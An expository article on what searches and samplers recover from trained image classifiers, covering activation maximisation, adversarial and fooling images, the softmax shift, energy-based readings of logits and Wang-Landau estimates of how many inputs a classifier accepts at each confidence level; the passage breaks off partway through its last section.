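# Sampling from trained neural networks, and whether what they learn recovers the data distribution

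## What does it mean to sample from a trained network?

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes. Anyone who has the network's weights can also search for a picture that makes a chosen output large. Researchers have done this since at least 2009, mostly to find out what a network has learned. With an ordinary classifier, a search for a high "dog" output usually ends in something close to television static, to which the network assigns a "dog" probability of 99% or more. One might have hoped for a picture of a dog if training on photographs had taught the network what dogs look like.

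People often loosely call such searches "sampling". In statistics, a sample is a draw from a probability distribution, so more probable outcomes come up more often. Some procedures called sampling don't draw from any distribution, and it is easy to blame the network for the procedure's limitations.

### Classifiers, gradients and data

Write an image as a vector x of D numbers. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 grey pixels, D is 784. For a colour photograph of 227 × 227 pixels it is 154,587. A classifier with K classes turns x into K real numbers, the logits, one for each class. Call the logit of class c f_c(x). The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum:

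$$p(y=c \mid x) = \frac{\exp f_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp f_k(x)}$$

The results are positive and add up to one for any input. A digit classifier given a photograph of a chair still divides all its probability among the ten digits, because it has no output for "none of these".

Training differentiates the network's error with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights. The same computation, with the weights frozen, gives the derivative of an output with respect to the pixels. This is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explain it through a linear approximation. Close to a given image x₀, the logit behaves like

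$$f_c(x) \approx f_c(x_0) + w \cdot (x - x_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

so each entry of w says how much the logit rises if one brightens that pixel a little. A single backward pass through the network yields all D entries.

The data distribution, p(x), is the probability distribution that the training images are drawn from. Nobody can write it down for photographs; we only have examples drawn from it. Most researchers assume that it occupies very little of the available space. Dimming the light in a photograph of a dog, or turning the dog's head, gives another plausible photograph, but adding an independent random number to every pixel does not. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the manifold hypothesis as the claim that real data lie on a low-dimensional surface, the data manifold, inside the high-dimensional space of all possible inputs. Directions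 in which natural images do not vary are called off-manifold directions, and if the hypothesis is right, the great majority of directions are off-manifold.

### Three procedures and what each returns

**Activation maximisation** looks for the input that drives a chosen output as high as possible. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the technique its name. They started from an image in which every pixel was an independent random number between 0 and 1, and then repeated the step

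$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where a is the activation of the chosen unit and ε a small step size. After every step they rescaled the image to the average norm (overall magnitude) of the training images, and they stopped when the activation no longer rose by much. Some such restraint is necessary. The logit of a linear model, for instance, grows for ever as the input moves along w, so without a bound there is no maximum to find.

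The search returns a maximum, or at least a local one. Running it again may not give anything new. When Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images for each unit, most led to roughly the same pattern.

**Gradient ascent to a threshold** uses nearly the same step and a different stopping rule. Choose a class c and a confidence τ, say 0.99. Start from random noise, follow the gradient

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \nabla_x \log p(y=c \mid x_t)$$

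and stop at the first image for which p(y=c | x) reaches τ. Nothing has been maximised. The search has found one member of a set, namely all the inputs to which the network gives class c at least the probability τ. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, study sets of this kind, and their simplest example shows how large one can be. For a single logistic unit, the inputs that excite it beyond a given level are all those on one side of a flat cut through the cube of possible images. They add a further condition, that a member must look natural, and they need a separate image-generating network to enforce it. A plain threshold search has no such condition.

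The search stops as soon as it enters the set, so the member it returns depends on where it started. If the edge of the set is close to the starting noise, the result is still mostly that noise.

**Langevin sampling** is the only one of the three that draws from a distribution. It needs the score, which is the gradient of log p(x) and points towards more probable inputs. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, give the rule as

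$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} \nabla_x \log p(x_{t-1}) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\, z_t$$

where z_t is fresh Gaussian noise at every step. The gradient pulls the image uphill and the noise knocks it about, and the sizes of the two are matched so that in the long run the chain visits each region as often as p prescribes. It gives an exact draw only in the limit, as the step size goes to zero and the number of steps to infinity. With finite steps, an exact sampler must also reject some of its moves. Practitioners often skip this and, as Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, note, they also tend to set the step size and the noise separately, which makes sampling faster and biased.

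The point where a distribution's density is highest can look nothing like a typical draw from it. A standard Gaussian over 784 pixels has its highest density where every pixel is zero, but almost every draw lies at a distance of about 28 (the square root of 784) from that point, and a blank image practically never comes up. Grathwohl and colleagues point out more generally that an input can have a high density and still be nearly impossible to draw if the region around it holds little probability. Erhan and colleagues saw a difference of this sort in a deep belief network, a model trained without labels that can generate images directly. Images drawn from the network resembled training examples, while activation maximisation on its units gave what looked more like parts of images.

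There is a catch in applying Langevin sampling to a classifier: it needs a distribution over images, and a classifier supplies only p(y | x). To draw images of class c one wants p(x | y=c), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to p(x) p(y=c | x). Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, turn this into an update with three separate weights:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla_x \log p(x_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_x \log p(y=c \mid x_t) + N(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

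The first term makes the image look more like a real picture of any kind, the second moves it towards class c, and the third adds noise for variety. Ordinary gradient ascent on a classifier is the case (0, 1, 0), which leaves out both p(x) and the noise. If only the noise were restored, a correctly run chain confined to the cube of possible images would sample from a density proportional to p(y=c | x), as if every arrangement of pixels had been equally likely to begin with. Its samples would concentrate where the inputs that the classifier accepts as class c take up the most volume.

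### What recovering the data distribution would take

A procedure that recovered the data distribution would have to return images that are realistic, that vary as much as real ones do, and that appear as often as they do in the data. A procedure can meet one of these requirements but not another. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues give the example of an earlier method, which searched the images a generator network could produce for ones that gave a high output for a chosen class. Its pictures of cardoons, a thistle-like plant, were realistic, but nearly all showed the same close-up of one plant against green. They resembled the training photographs that produced the highest cardoon output, while random training photographs of cardoons were much more varied.

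Frequency is the hardest of the three to check by eye. If a search produced flawless, varied handwritten digits but half of them were sevens, it would look like a success even though the distribution was wrong. Neither activation maximisation nor a threshold search is built to get frequencies right, since no part of either procedure refers to how common anything is. For these two methods, a failure of realism is the informative one, because they could in principle return realistic images, and whether they do depends on which images the network scores highly.

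### The early demonstrations

The first results on large classifiers were encouraging. Simonyan and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For each class, they started from a blank image and maximised the logit minus a penalty λ‖x‖² on large pixel values. The resulting images were ghostly but had recognisable parts, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. They maximised the logit rather than the softmax probability because, in any such search, the probability of a class can also rise when the logits of other classes fall. Maximising the probability gave poorer images. They did not report how confident the network was in any of the images.

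In the same month, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started the search from real photographs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label, and adjusted the weight until the label changed. This worked on every image they tried. AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, labelled a set of altered photographs "ostrich" although the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two grey levels out of 255. They named such inputs adversarial examples.

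Szegedy and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations: that the network is fragile to any small change, and that the flaws are unique to each network. On MNIST, designed changes with an average size of 0.058 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused it no errors, so the errors depend on the direction of the change. They also trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and enlarged the changes designed for one of them to size 0.1. The other network got 43% of the altered images wrong, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

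An adversarial example still looks like the photograph it came from. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images without starting from a photograph. They had hoped for recognisable pictures but did not get them. Their best-known images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which uses no gradients. It keeps the best image found so far for each class, picks one at random, mutates it, and replaces the stored image for any class in which the mutant scores higher. They encoded images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel is a separate number that starts out random. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which favours symmetry and repetition.

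On LeNet, a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94%, the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce images of static that the network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. The direct encoding was less successful on AlexNet, where the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though static reached 99% or more for 45 of them. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, with patterns that people could not name, though some made sense once they knew the label (red stitching on white for a baseball). For comparison, the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) gives AlexNet's median confidence on real validation photographs as 60.3%, or 86.7% on the ones it classified correctly.

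Nguyen and colleagues also ran the threshold search, starting from the average ImageNet image plus faint noise and following the gradient of the class probability until it reached 99.99%. The images were again mostly unrecognisable. Adding a penalty on image size, much as in the experiments on class images a year earlier, made them easier to recognise and lowered the confidence slightly. This partly reconciles the two sets of results, because the penalty is an assumption about images that the experimenter adds to the search.

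Nguyen and colleagues tested whether retraining would fix the problem. They added their fooling images to the training set as an extra class, then evolved new ones against the retrained network. On MNIST, fifteen rounds of this made no lasting difference. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network had largely learned to detect the style of the indirect encoding, since it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with that encoding into the fooling class.

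### The puzzle

Newer networks still have these problems. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the evolutionary experiments and extended them to newer classifiers. The direct encoding reached a median of 95% on ViT-B/16, a transformer, compared with about 22% on AlexNet. They then tried a cruder method that starts from a black image and changes one random pixel value at a time, keeping a change only if the target probability rises. This method reached a median of 99.6% on the same transformer with under 4% of the image altered. Gradient searches inside other kinds of network have the same problem. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), on image-generating diffusion models, still treats the drift into high-frequency noise as the main failure to guard against.

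Finding noise that a network accepts may not even take a search. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise to an MNIST classifier. It gave some digit a probability above one half on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those cases. Noise that a network accepts is therefore not rare, which fits poorly with the initial suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that the inputs that fool a network might be extremely improbable ones scattered finely among the normal ones, as the rational numbers are among the reals. The result doesn't settle whether adversarial examples are rare.

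Yet these networks do generalise in the usual sense, in that they accurately classify images they never saw in training. Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, fine-tuned DINOv3, a large pretrained vision transformer, on MNIST until it classified 99.8% of the validation digits correctly. Then they started from random images and solved for inputs that the network would classify as each digit. For all ten digits, they found images that look like random noise but that the network assigned to the target digit with a probability of at least 0.9.

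## Does training a classifier tell it how likely its inputs are?

Ordinary training doesn't teach a classifier how likely its inputs are. The loss depends on how well the network predicts the labels of its training images, not on what the logits imply about how common those images are. So a network like the fine-tuned DINOv3 can classify 99.8% of digits correctly without having a usable estimate of p(x). A few lines of algebra prove this, but training could still get p(x) roughly right by accident, so experiments are needed to find out what a trained network's logits imply in practice.

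### What cross-entropy measures

The usual loss is the cross-entropy. For an image x with label y it equals −log p̂(y | x), where p̂ is the probability that the network gives. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, use a standard identity that splits its average over the data into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[H(p(\cdot\mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

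The first part is the entropy of the true labels, which measures how ambiguous the images are and doesn't depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the network's class probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they agree. Perfect training therefore gives p̂(y | x) = p(y | x).

In the expected cross-entropy loss, p(x) appears only as a weight on each input's error. If an input has no chance of occurring in the data, the network can predict anything for it without changing the loss. For other inputs, p(x) determines how much each error counts, so a network too small to fit everything will do better on common inputs than on rare ones. This leaves some trace of p(x) in the network's parameters, but the network never has to output p(x) or anything that could be used to calculate it. The log-probability of an image together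 with its label is log p(x) + log p(y | x), and cross-entropy trains only the second term.

### The softmax shift

Take any function g(x) that assigns one number to each image, and add it to every logit. The new class probabilities are

$$\frac{\exp(f_c(x)+g(x))}{\sum_k \exp(f_k(x)+g(x))} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\exp f_c(x)}{e^{g(x)}\sum_k \exp f_k(x)} = p(y=c\mid x)$$

The factor e^{g(x)} cancels, so the predictions and the loss stay the same on every possible input. But the input gradient of each logit changes from ∇f_c to ∇f_c + ∇g.

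Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that one can change a classifier's logit gradients arbitrarily without changing the classifier. The softmax uses only the differences between logits, so adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves its output unchanged. With the right g, any single logit can be turned into any function. For example, suppose h(x) peaks at one particular photograph of a teapot. Adding g = h − f_dog to every logit turns the "dog" logit, f_dog, into h. Activation maximisation on that logit will then produce the teapot, although the network still labels every image exactly as before.

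In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) applied a shift of this kind to VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They increased every logit by ten times the summed activation of the units in the top-left corner of the last pooling layer. Then they ran Grad-CAM, which uses gradients with respect to a late layer to mark which parts of a picture raised a given output. The shift affects these gradients in the same way as gradients with respect to the pixels. When they used the logits, the heatmap for a soccer ball moved to the upper left corner of the picture, and the heatmap for the class "maze" appeared there too. Heatmaps computed from the class probabilities did not move.

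Further training would not repair the altered network, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the added term is exactly zero. In any softmax classifier, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to logit k is p̂(y=k | x), minus one if k is the correct class. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so training directly changes the differences between logits but not their average. The average still changes, because the logits share most of their weights, but nothing pushes it towards log p(x).

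### Reading the logits as an energy

An energy-based model assigns each input a number E(x) and defines p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where the constant Z makes the total probability equal to one. Nobody can usually compute Z, but Langevin sampling doesn't need it, because a constant has no gradient. Grathwohl and colleagues observed that one can read the logits of any classifier this way. Let the energy of an image together with a class be minus the logit, −f_c(x). Then

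$$p_\theta(x, y=c) = \frac{\exp f_c(x)}{Z}, \qquad p_\theta(x) = \frac{\sum_k \exp f_k(x)}{Z}$$

where the second formula is the first one summed over the classes. Dividing the first by the second cancels Z and gives back the softmax, so the reading is consistent with everything the classifier predicts. They described it as a generative model hidden within every standard classifier. Researchers still use it: *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) sets out the same definitions.

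The hidden model exists, but ordinary training hasn't fitted it to anything. The softmax shift multiplies p_θ(x) by e^{g(x)}, up to the constant. Given any density q(x) that is positive everywhere, one can choose

$$g(x) = \log q(x) - \log \sum_k \exp f_k(x)$$

and the implied density becomes q. A classifier with perfect predictions is thus compatible with every such density over images, including one that puts nearly all its probability on static. Grathwohl and colleagues were explicit that they were using an "extra degree of freedom" in the logits, and they went on to train the network on log p(x) as well, which later work such as *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) builds on. Without that extra training the freedom stays unused.

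Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, rewrote the cross-entropy in these terms as E(x, y) − E(x), the energy of the image with its correct label minus the energy of the image alone. Raising both energies by the same amount at every training image leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't favor networks that give real images low energy, which a sampler would need.

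### An example with two Gaussians

Let the inputs be single numbers from two equally common classes. The right-hand class follows N(+2, 1), a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, and the left-hand class follows N(−2, 1). The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at x is

$$-\frac{(x-2)^2}{2} + \frac{(x+2)^2}{2} = 4x$$

so any pair of logits that differ by 4x gives the correct class probabilities at every x. The simplest choice is +2x and −2x. No classifier can do better on this problem, since the remaining errors come from the overlap between the classes.

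If we read these logits as an energy, the implied density is proportional to e^{2x} + e^{−2x} = 2cosh(2x), which grows without limit in both directions. The true density is proportional to e^{−x²/2} cosh(2x). The table compares the two, each scaled to equal 1 at x = 2, the centre of the right-hand class.

| x | Probability of the right-hand class | Density implied by the logits ±2x | True density |
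|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 403 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8.9 million | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The density implied by the logits makes x = 5 about 403 times as likely as x = 2, when it is actually about 90 times less likely. Over the whole number line, the implied density has an infinite total, so no Z can normalize it. Images avoid this problem because pixel values have limits, but the density can still concentrate near those limits.

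The gradient of the implied log-density is 2tanh(2x), which is close to +2 when x is well above zero and close to −2 when x is well below it, so a Langevin chain drifts outwards forever. Subtracting x²/2 from both logits changes the gradient to 2tanh(2x) − x, which pulls the chain back towards one of the two class centres. The implied density then matches the true density exactly. The class probabilities are unchanged at every x, so no test of the classifier's predictions could distinguish the two versions.

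The labels don't determine the right correction either. Suppose the classes had been N(+1, ½) and N(−1, ½), or N(+4, 2) and N(−4, 2). The log-ratio of the densities is 4x in both cases, so the best possible classifier is the same function as before. Someone who has only the class probabilities therefore can't tell which of these three distributions produced the data.

### What trained networks imply in practice

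Algebraically, the implied density could be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret measured it in an ordinary network, an 18-layer ResNet with 78.01% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. They avoided Z by using ratios. Adding noise η to an image x of class i multiplies the implied density by exp(f_i(x+η) − f_i(x)), which takes two passes through the network to compute. Averaged over the dataset, the implied density was higher for noisy images than for the real photographs they came from.

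Zhu and colleagues found much the same thing when they mapped the energy around a photograph from CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes. In an ordinary classifier, the photograph had high energy and the low-energy region lay to one side, so a search that lowers the energy moves away from the data. Their map agrees with the average over CIFAR-100, but it is more an illustration than a measurement because it shows a two-dimensional slice around a single image.

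Srinivas and Fleuret then tried to change the implied density. Their proof shows that the logit gradients can be altered without limit and without losing accuracy, but in their experiments they retrained the network with extra penalties, which lowered its accuracy somewhat. One penalty, score matching, brings the logit gradients closer to the score of the real data. Another, which they called anti-score-matching, makes the fit worse. A third keeps the logit gradients small. They then ran gradient ascent on the logits from random inputs and used a separately trained classifier to check how often the results belonged to the intended class.

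| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Samples that the second classifier assigned to the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Small gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

The network trained with anti-score-matching was a better classifier than the score-matched one but produced far worse samples. Across a wider range of score-matching settings, networks with accuracies between 75% and 77% had sample scores from 64% to 86%. Accuracy is evidently a poor guide to the implied density. Zhu and colleagues found the same when they trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on images with different amounts of added noise. The classifiers had almost the same accuracy on clean images, but only the one trained with the most noise produced recognisable cars, birds and ships.

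The ordinary network's 59% is well above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes. If its logit gradients were arbitrary, another network should not have recognised its samples. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that ordinary training aligns the implied density with the data to some degree, perhaps because stochastic gradient descent (the standard training algorithm) tends to favour small gradients, though they left this open. The second network may instead have recognised patterns that no person would, since Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST that adversarial changes designed for one network also fool others. None of the samples from any of the networks looked realistic.

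The experiments above used plain gradient ascent. Zhao, Cao and Lin (2021), in *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators*, instead ran a Langevin sampler on ordinary classifiers, including a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and another trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They started from uniform random pixels. The network's confidence in the samples levelled off close to one within 10 to 100 steps. In a plot of the network's internal representations, the confident samples lay apart from all the real classes. Even after 10,000 steps, the image that the SVHN network labelled "6" was an irregular pattern.

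This isn't a clean test of the density that Grathwohl and colleagues defined. Zhao and colleagues wanted to find the network's confident mistakes and train it to stop making them, and they built a different energy, meant to be low where the class probabilities are concentrated on few classes. They also used only the sign of each gradient component, which speeds up the search but means the chain no longer samples exactly from any stated density. Still, the sampler used noise and a decaying step size and ran for a long time without producing inputs that resemble the data.

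### Do class probabilities give a better gradient?

The shift changes the logits but not the class probabilities, so the gradient of log p(y=c | x) is a real property of the classifier. One could follow that gradient instead, as the threshold search does.

The classifier's gradient, ∇ log p(c | x), is well defined, but it isn't enough to sample from class c. By Bayes' rule, a sampler also needs ∇ log p(x), which a classifier doesn't supply. In the two-Gaussian example at x = 5, the two terms for the right-hand class sum to −3, which points back towards the centre at 2. Almost all of this comes from ∇ log p(x). The classifier's term is about +0.000000008, which points away from the centre. It is positive at every x, so a search that follows it alone keeps increasing x.

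Class probabilities depend only on the relative densities of the classes at each input. At x = 10 both classes have a vanishingly small density, but the right-hand one is e⁴⁰ times larger, so the classifier is far more certain there than at x = 2, where the real data are. Adding noise to the search doesn't help much. A Langevin chain that used only the classifier's gradient, confined to the interval from −10 to 10, would spread almost evenly over the positive half. About 38% of its samples would fall between 0 and 4, where about 95% of the real class lies. If one of the classes were "not real data", the class probabilities would carry some information about how natural an input is, but ordinary label sets contain no such class.

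Classifier guidance, a method of generating images with the help of a classifier, already works around this. It takes an estimate of ∇ log p(x) from a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) and uses the classifier's gradient only to steer the result towards a class. Sahu and colleagues proved that even this steering term can be unreliable when the classifier's cross-entropy is low. For very general data, they constructed classifiers whose class probabilities get arbitrarily close to the true ones at every input, while the error in the gradients stays the same or grows. They did this by adding a tiny ripple of very high frequency, which hardly changes a function's value but can change its slope a great deal.

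They checked this numerically with two classes in 50 dimensions. As they raised the frequency of the ripple from 10 to 1,000 and shrank its height in proportion, the average KL divergence fell from about 2 × 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, while the mean squared error of the gradient stayed near 0.343. When they shrank the height more slowly, the divergence still fell from about 0.02 to 0.002, but the gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300. They measured these errors on inputs drawn from the data distribution, where training at least constrains the probabilities.

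These classifiers were constructed to fail, and the theorem doesn't show that training produces them. Sahu and colleagues also proved that a small KL divergence guarantees a small gradient error if the classifier is about as smooth as the true class probabilities after noise is added to the data. Cutting the divergence a hundredfold lowers the bound on the error only about tenfold, and they note that typical deep classifiers may not meet some of the smoothness conditions. Practitioners tend to enforce smoothness separately. For example, *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier's gradient to correct an image generator's output, and adds adversarial training and a penalty on misaligned gradients to keep that gradient meaningful.

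Class probabilities carry some information about whether an input is familiar. Grathwohl and colleagues tested how well the highest class probability of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier separates CIFAR-10 images from other pictures. A random CIFAR-10 image got a higher top probability than a random picture of a house number about 93% of the time, and than a random celebrity face about 62% of the time, where 50% would be chance. But a gradient search selects inputs for high confidence, and nobody had selected those pictures that way. When Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and used gradients to raise the probability of "car" above 0.9 in an ordinary classifier, they got unstructured noise.

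## What kinds of input does a trained classifier accept with confidence?

Almost all the inputs that an ordinary classifier accepts with confidence are images that people can't recognise, at least in the few networks where researchers have measured this. This is partly because nearly every possible image looks like noise, and ordinary training doesn't penalise high confidence on noise.

### Why the number of inputs matters

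Very few of the possible 28 × 28 grey images look like digits. If each pixel has one of 256 values, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. A generous count of the readable ones might assume 10¹⁰⁰ different clean digits, each of which stays readable when every pixel moves by up to 10 grey levels in either direction. Each clean digit then accounts for at most 21⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10¹⁰³⁷. That gives at most about 10¹¹³⁷ readable images, which is fewer than one in 10⁷⁵⁰.

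Most of the images that a classifier confidently accepts could be digits only if it were unsure about nearly all images that aren't digits. Cross-entropy training doesn't reward that uncertainty.

The numbers also determine where a sampler goes. Suppose a sampler draws each image with a probability proportional to e^{f(x)}, where f is the logit of the chosen class, and let N(z) be the number of images whose logit is about z. The chance of drawing an image with logit z is then proportional to

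$$N(z)\, e^{z} = \exp\big(z + \ln N(z)\big)$$

so the sampler spends its time where z + ln N(z) is largest, which may be far from where z is largest. If raising the logit by 10 makes images e⁵⁰⁰ times rarer, the sampler will practically never get there.

Gradient ascent moves towards images that the classifier scores more highly, however rare they are. It usually starts from noise and ends at an image the classifier accepts. But if unrecognisable images vastly outnumber digits among the accepted images, the search will end at a digit only if something biases it towards digits.

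### Counting the inputs at each logit

To find out how N(z) behaves in a real network, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, estimated it for small classifiers. Drawing images at random doesn't work, because practically all of them land at the commonest logits. Liu and colleagues instead adapted the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists use to count how many states of a system have each energy, and put the logit in place of the energy. It works as follows:

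1. Divide the range of logits into bins of width 1. For each bin, keep an estimate S of the logarithm of the number of images in it, and a count H of visits. Set both to zero and start from a test image.
2. Propose a change to the image x that turns it into x′. Accept the change with probability min(1, e^{S(x)−S(x′)} q(x|x′)/q(x′|x)), where S(x) is the estimate for the bin that x falls in and q is the probability of proposing a given change. The exponential favours bins that have looked rare so far, and the ratio corrects for changes that are easier to propose in one direction than the other.
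3. Add a fixed amount to S for the current bin, and add one to its H.
4. Once the visits are spread roughly evenly over the bins, halve the fixed amount, reset H to zero, keep S, and carry on.

Each visit to a bin makes the chain less likely to return to it, so the chain keeps moving from common logits towards rare ones. It visits all bins equally often only when S matches the true log-counts up to a constant.

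The original algorithm proposes random pixel changes. On one of the digit networks, it spent 60 million steps (about ten days) between logits of −55 and −53. Liu and colleagues used the gradient of S with respect to the pixels to propose changes that lead to rarer bins, and their version covered logits from −55 to 18 within two rounds.

One test of the method used black-and-white images of 5 × 5 pixels. There are only 2²⁵ of these, about 34 million, so every one could be run through a small network that told zeros from ones with 99.7% accuracy. The estimated histogram of logits matched the full count almost exactly. It had a single broad peak near −5, on the "zero" side, although one might have expected separate peaks for zeros and ones, with the meaningless images between them at a logit of zero.

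The main experiment used full-size MNIST zeros and ones and a convolutional network with 97.8% accuracy. The network has a single logit, which is positive for "one" and negative for "zero". Real test images had logits between −20 and 12. Almost all possible images had logits near −55, where the network gives "zero" a probability within about 10⁻²⁴ of 1. The network therefore classified these images as zeros with more confidence than it did any real zero.

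According to the histogram, images with a logit of −20 were e²⁰⁰⁰ times rarer than the dominant ones, and images with a logit of 18 were e⁵⁵⁰⁰ times rarer. The second factor can't be right, because there are only about e⁴³⁴⁷ images of this size, and a bin that much rarer than another would contain less than one image. The first factor is possible, but it comes from the same run, and Liu and colleagues had no proof that their combination of two samplers converges, so both figures are best read as rough.

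The volume argument holds even if these estimates are far off. Raising z from −55 to −20 multiplies e^z by e³⁵ but divides N(z) by e²⁰⁰⁰. If the true exponent for N(z) were 200 instead of 2,000, a sampler would still stay with the dominant images.

Liu and colleagues also grouped the images by logit, in steps of five, and inspected 200 from each group. They left 50,000 pixel changes between successive images to make them nearly independent. They found no recognisable digits among the images with very positive or very negative logits. The only visible trend was that more images had a black background as the logit rose, and they suspected that the network relied on the background to tell the digits apart.

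Liu and colleagues ran the same sampler on a ResNet-18, a deeper network that classified every test image correctly. The sampler found logits from about −220 to −33 and then reached a sharp drop in the histogram, so they ran it separately between −30 and 20. The images were again unrecognisable, with patterns like those from the smaller network. The sampler had not converged, and they drew no conclusions about how rare the different logits were in this network.

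### How many of the accepted inputs people recognise

A follow-up by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OMNIINPUT*, turned these histograms into a test of classifiers. People looked at sampled images from each bin and rated them from 0 (not a one) to 1 (clearly a one). With r(z) as the average rating at logit z, the precision of a classifier above a threshold λ is

$$\text{precision}(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_{z \ge \lambda} r(z)\, N(z)}{\sum_{z \ge \lambda} N(z)}$$

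This is the fraction of images above the threshold that people agree are ones, counting every possible image equally. Since N(z) usually changes very steeply, the result depends almost entirely on the bin above the threshold with the most images, and a few good digits at the highest logits would barely change it.

The numerator also gives the classifier's recall (the share of all possible ones that it accepts), up to an unknown constant that is the same for every network. The table compares five networks. The multilayer perceptron has no convolutions, and the energy-based ResNet learned to generate ones instead of separating them from zeros.

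| Network | Accuracy on test digits | Sampled images with high "one" logits | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 97.87% | Unstructured, on black backgrounds | About zero |
| Convolutional network, trained with added noise | 99.33% | Almost no digits | About zero |
| Multilayer perceptron | 99.95% | Like a zero with black and white swapped | Fairly high |
| ResNet, trained with added noise | 99.95% | Mostly ones covered in noise | Highest |
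| ResNet, energy-based | Not a two-class classifier | Clear ones, with little variation in noise | Fairly good, but low recall |

The perceptron's result shows how easily this kind of test can overstate what a network has learned. Swapping black and white in a picture of a zero leaves a bright patch in the middle, which people rated as a one. The perceptron may have learned only that ones are bright in the middle, where zeros are dark.

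Adding noise to the training images greatly helped the ResNet. At a logit of 43, people gave its images an average rating of 0.9. The noise did not help the convolutional network, so noisy training data alone isn't enough. Liu and colleagues stressed that their findings apply to the networks they trained and don't settle which architecture or training method is better.

They also tested a ResNet that distinguished aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 with 93.34% accuracy, examining 299 bins with about 100 images each. Some images at the extremes seemed to contain shapes, but hardly any were informative, and precision was again close to zero. A sampler similar to Langevin sampling gave the same kind of images, which makes it less likely that the Wang–Landau method itself produced the noise.

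Human ratings were hard to replace with an automatic measure. Liu and colleagues tried the Fréchet Inception Distance, a common measure of how closely generated images match real ones, where lower scores are better. The convolutional network's meaningless images scored between 346 and 365, and the noise-trained ResNet's readable ones scored between 360 and 376. The measure relies on features from another neural network, and nobody has checked those features on inputs like these.

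A classifier that handled every possible image correctly would pass this test, and sampling inputs that give it high outputs would generate digits. Liu and colleagues therefore speculated that a perfect classifier and a perfect generator would be the same model.

### The most confident images among 134 million

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) report a more encouraging result in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They shrank MNIST digits to 9 × 9 pixels, the smallest size at which the digits stayed recognisable, and made every pixel black or white. They trained a small convolutional network on these images, then drew 2²⁷ images (about 134 million) uniformly at random from the 2⁸¹ possible ones. For each digit, they selected the five images that the network most confidently classified as that digit.

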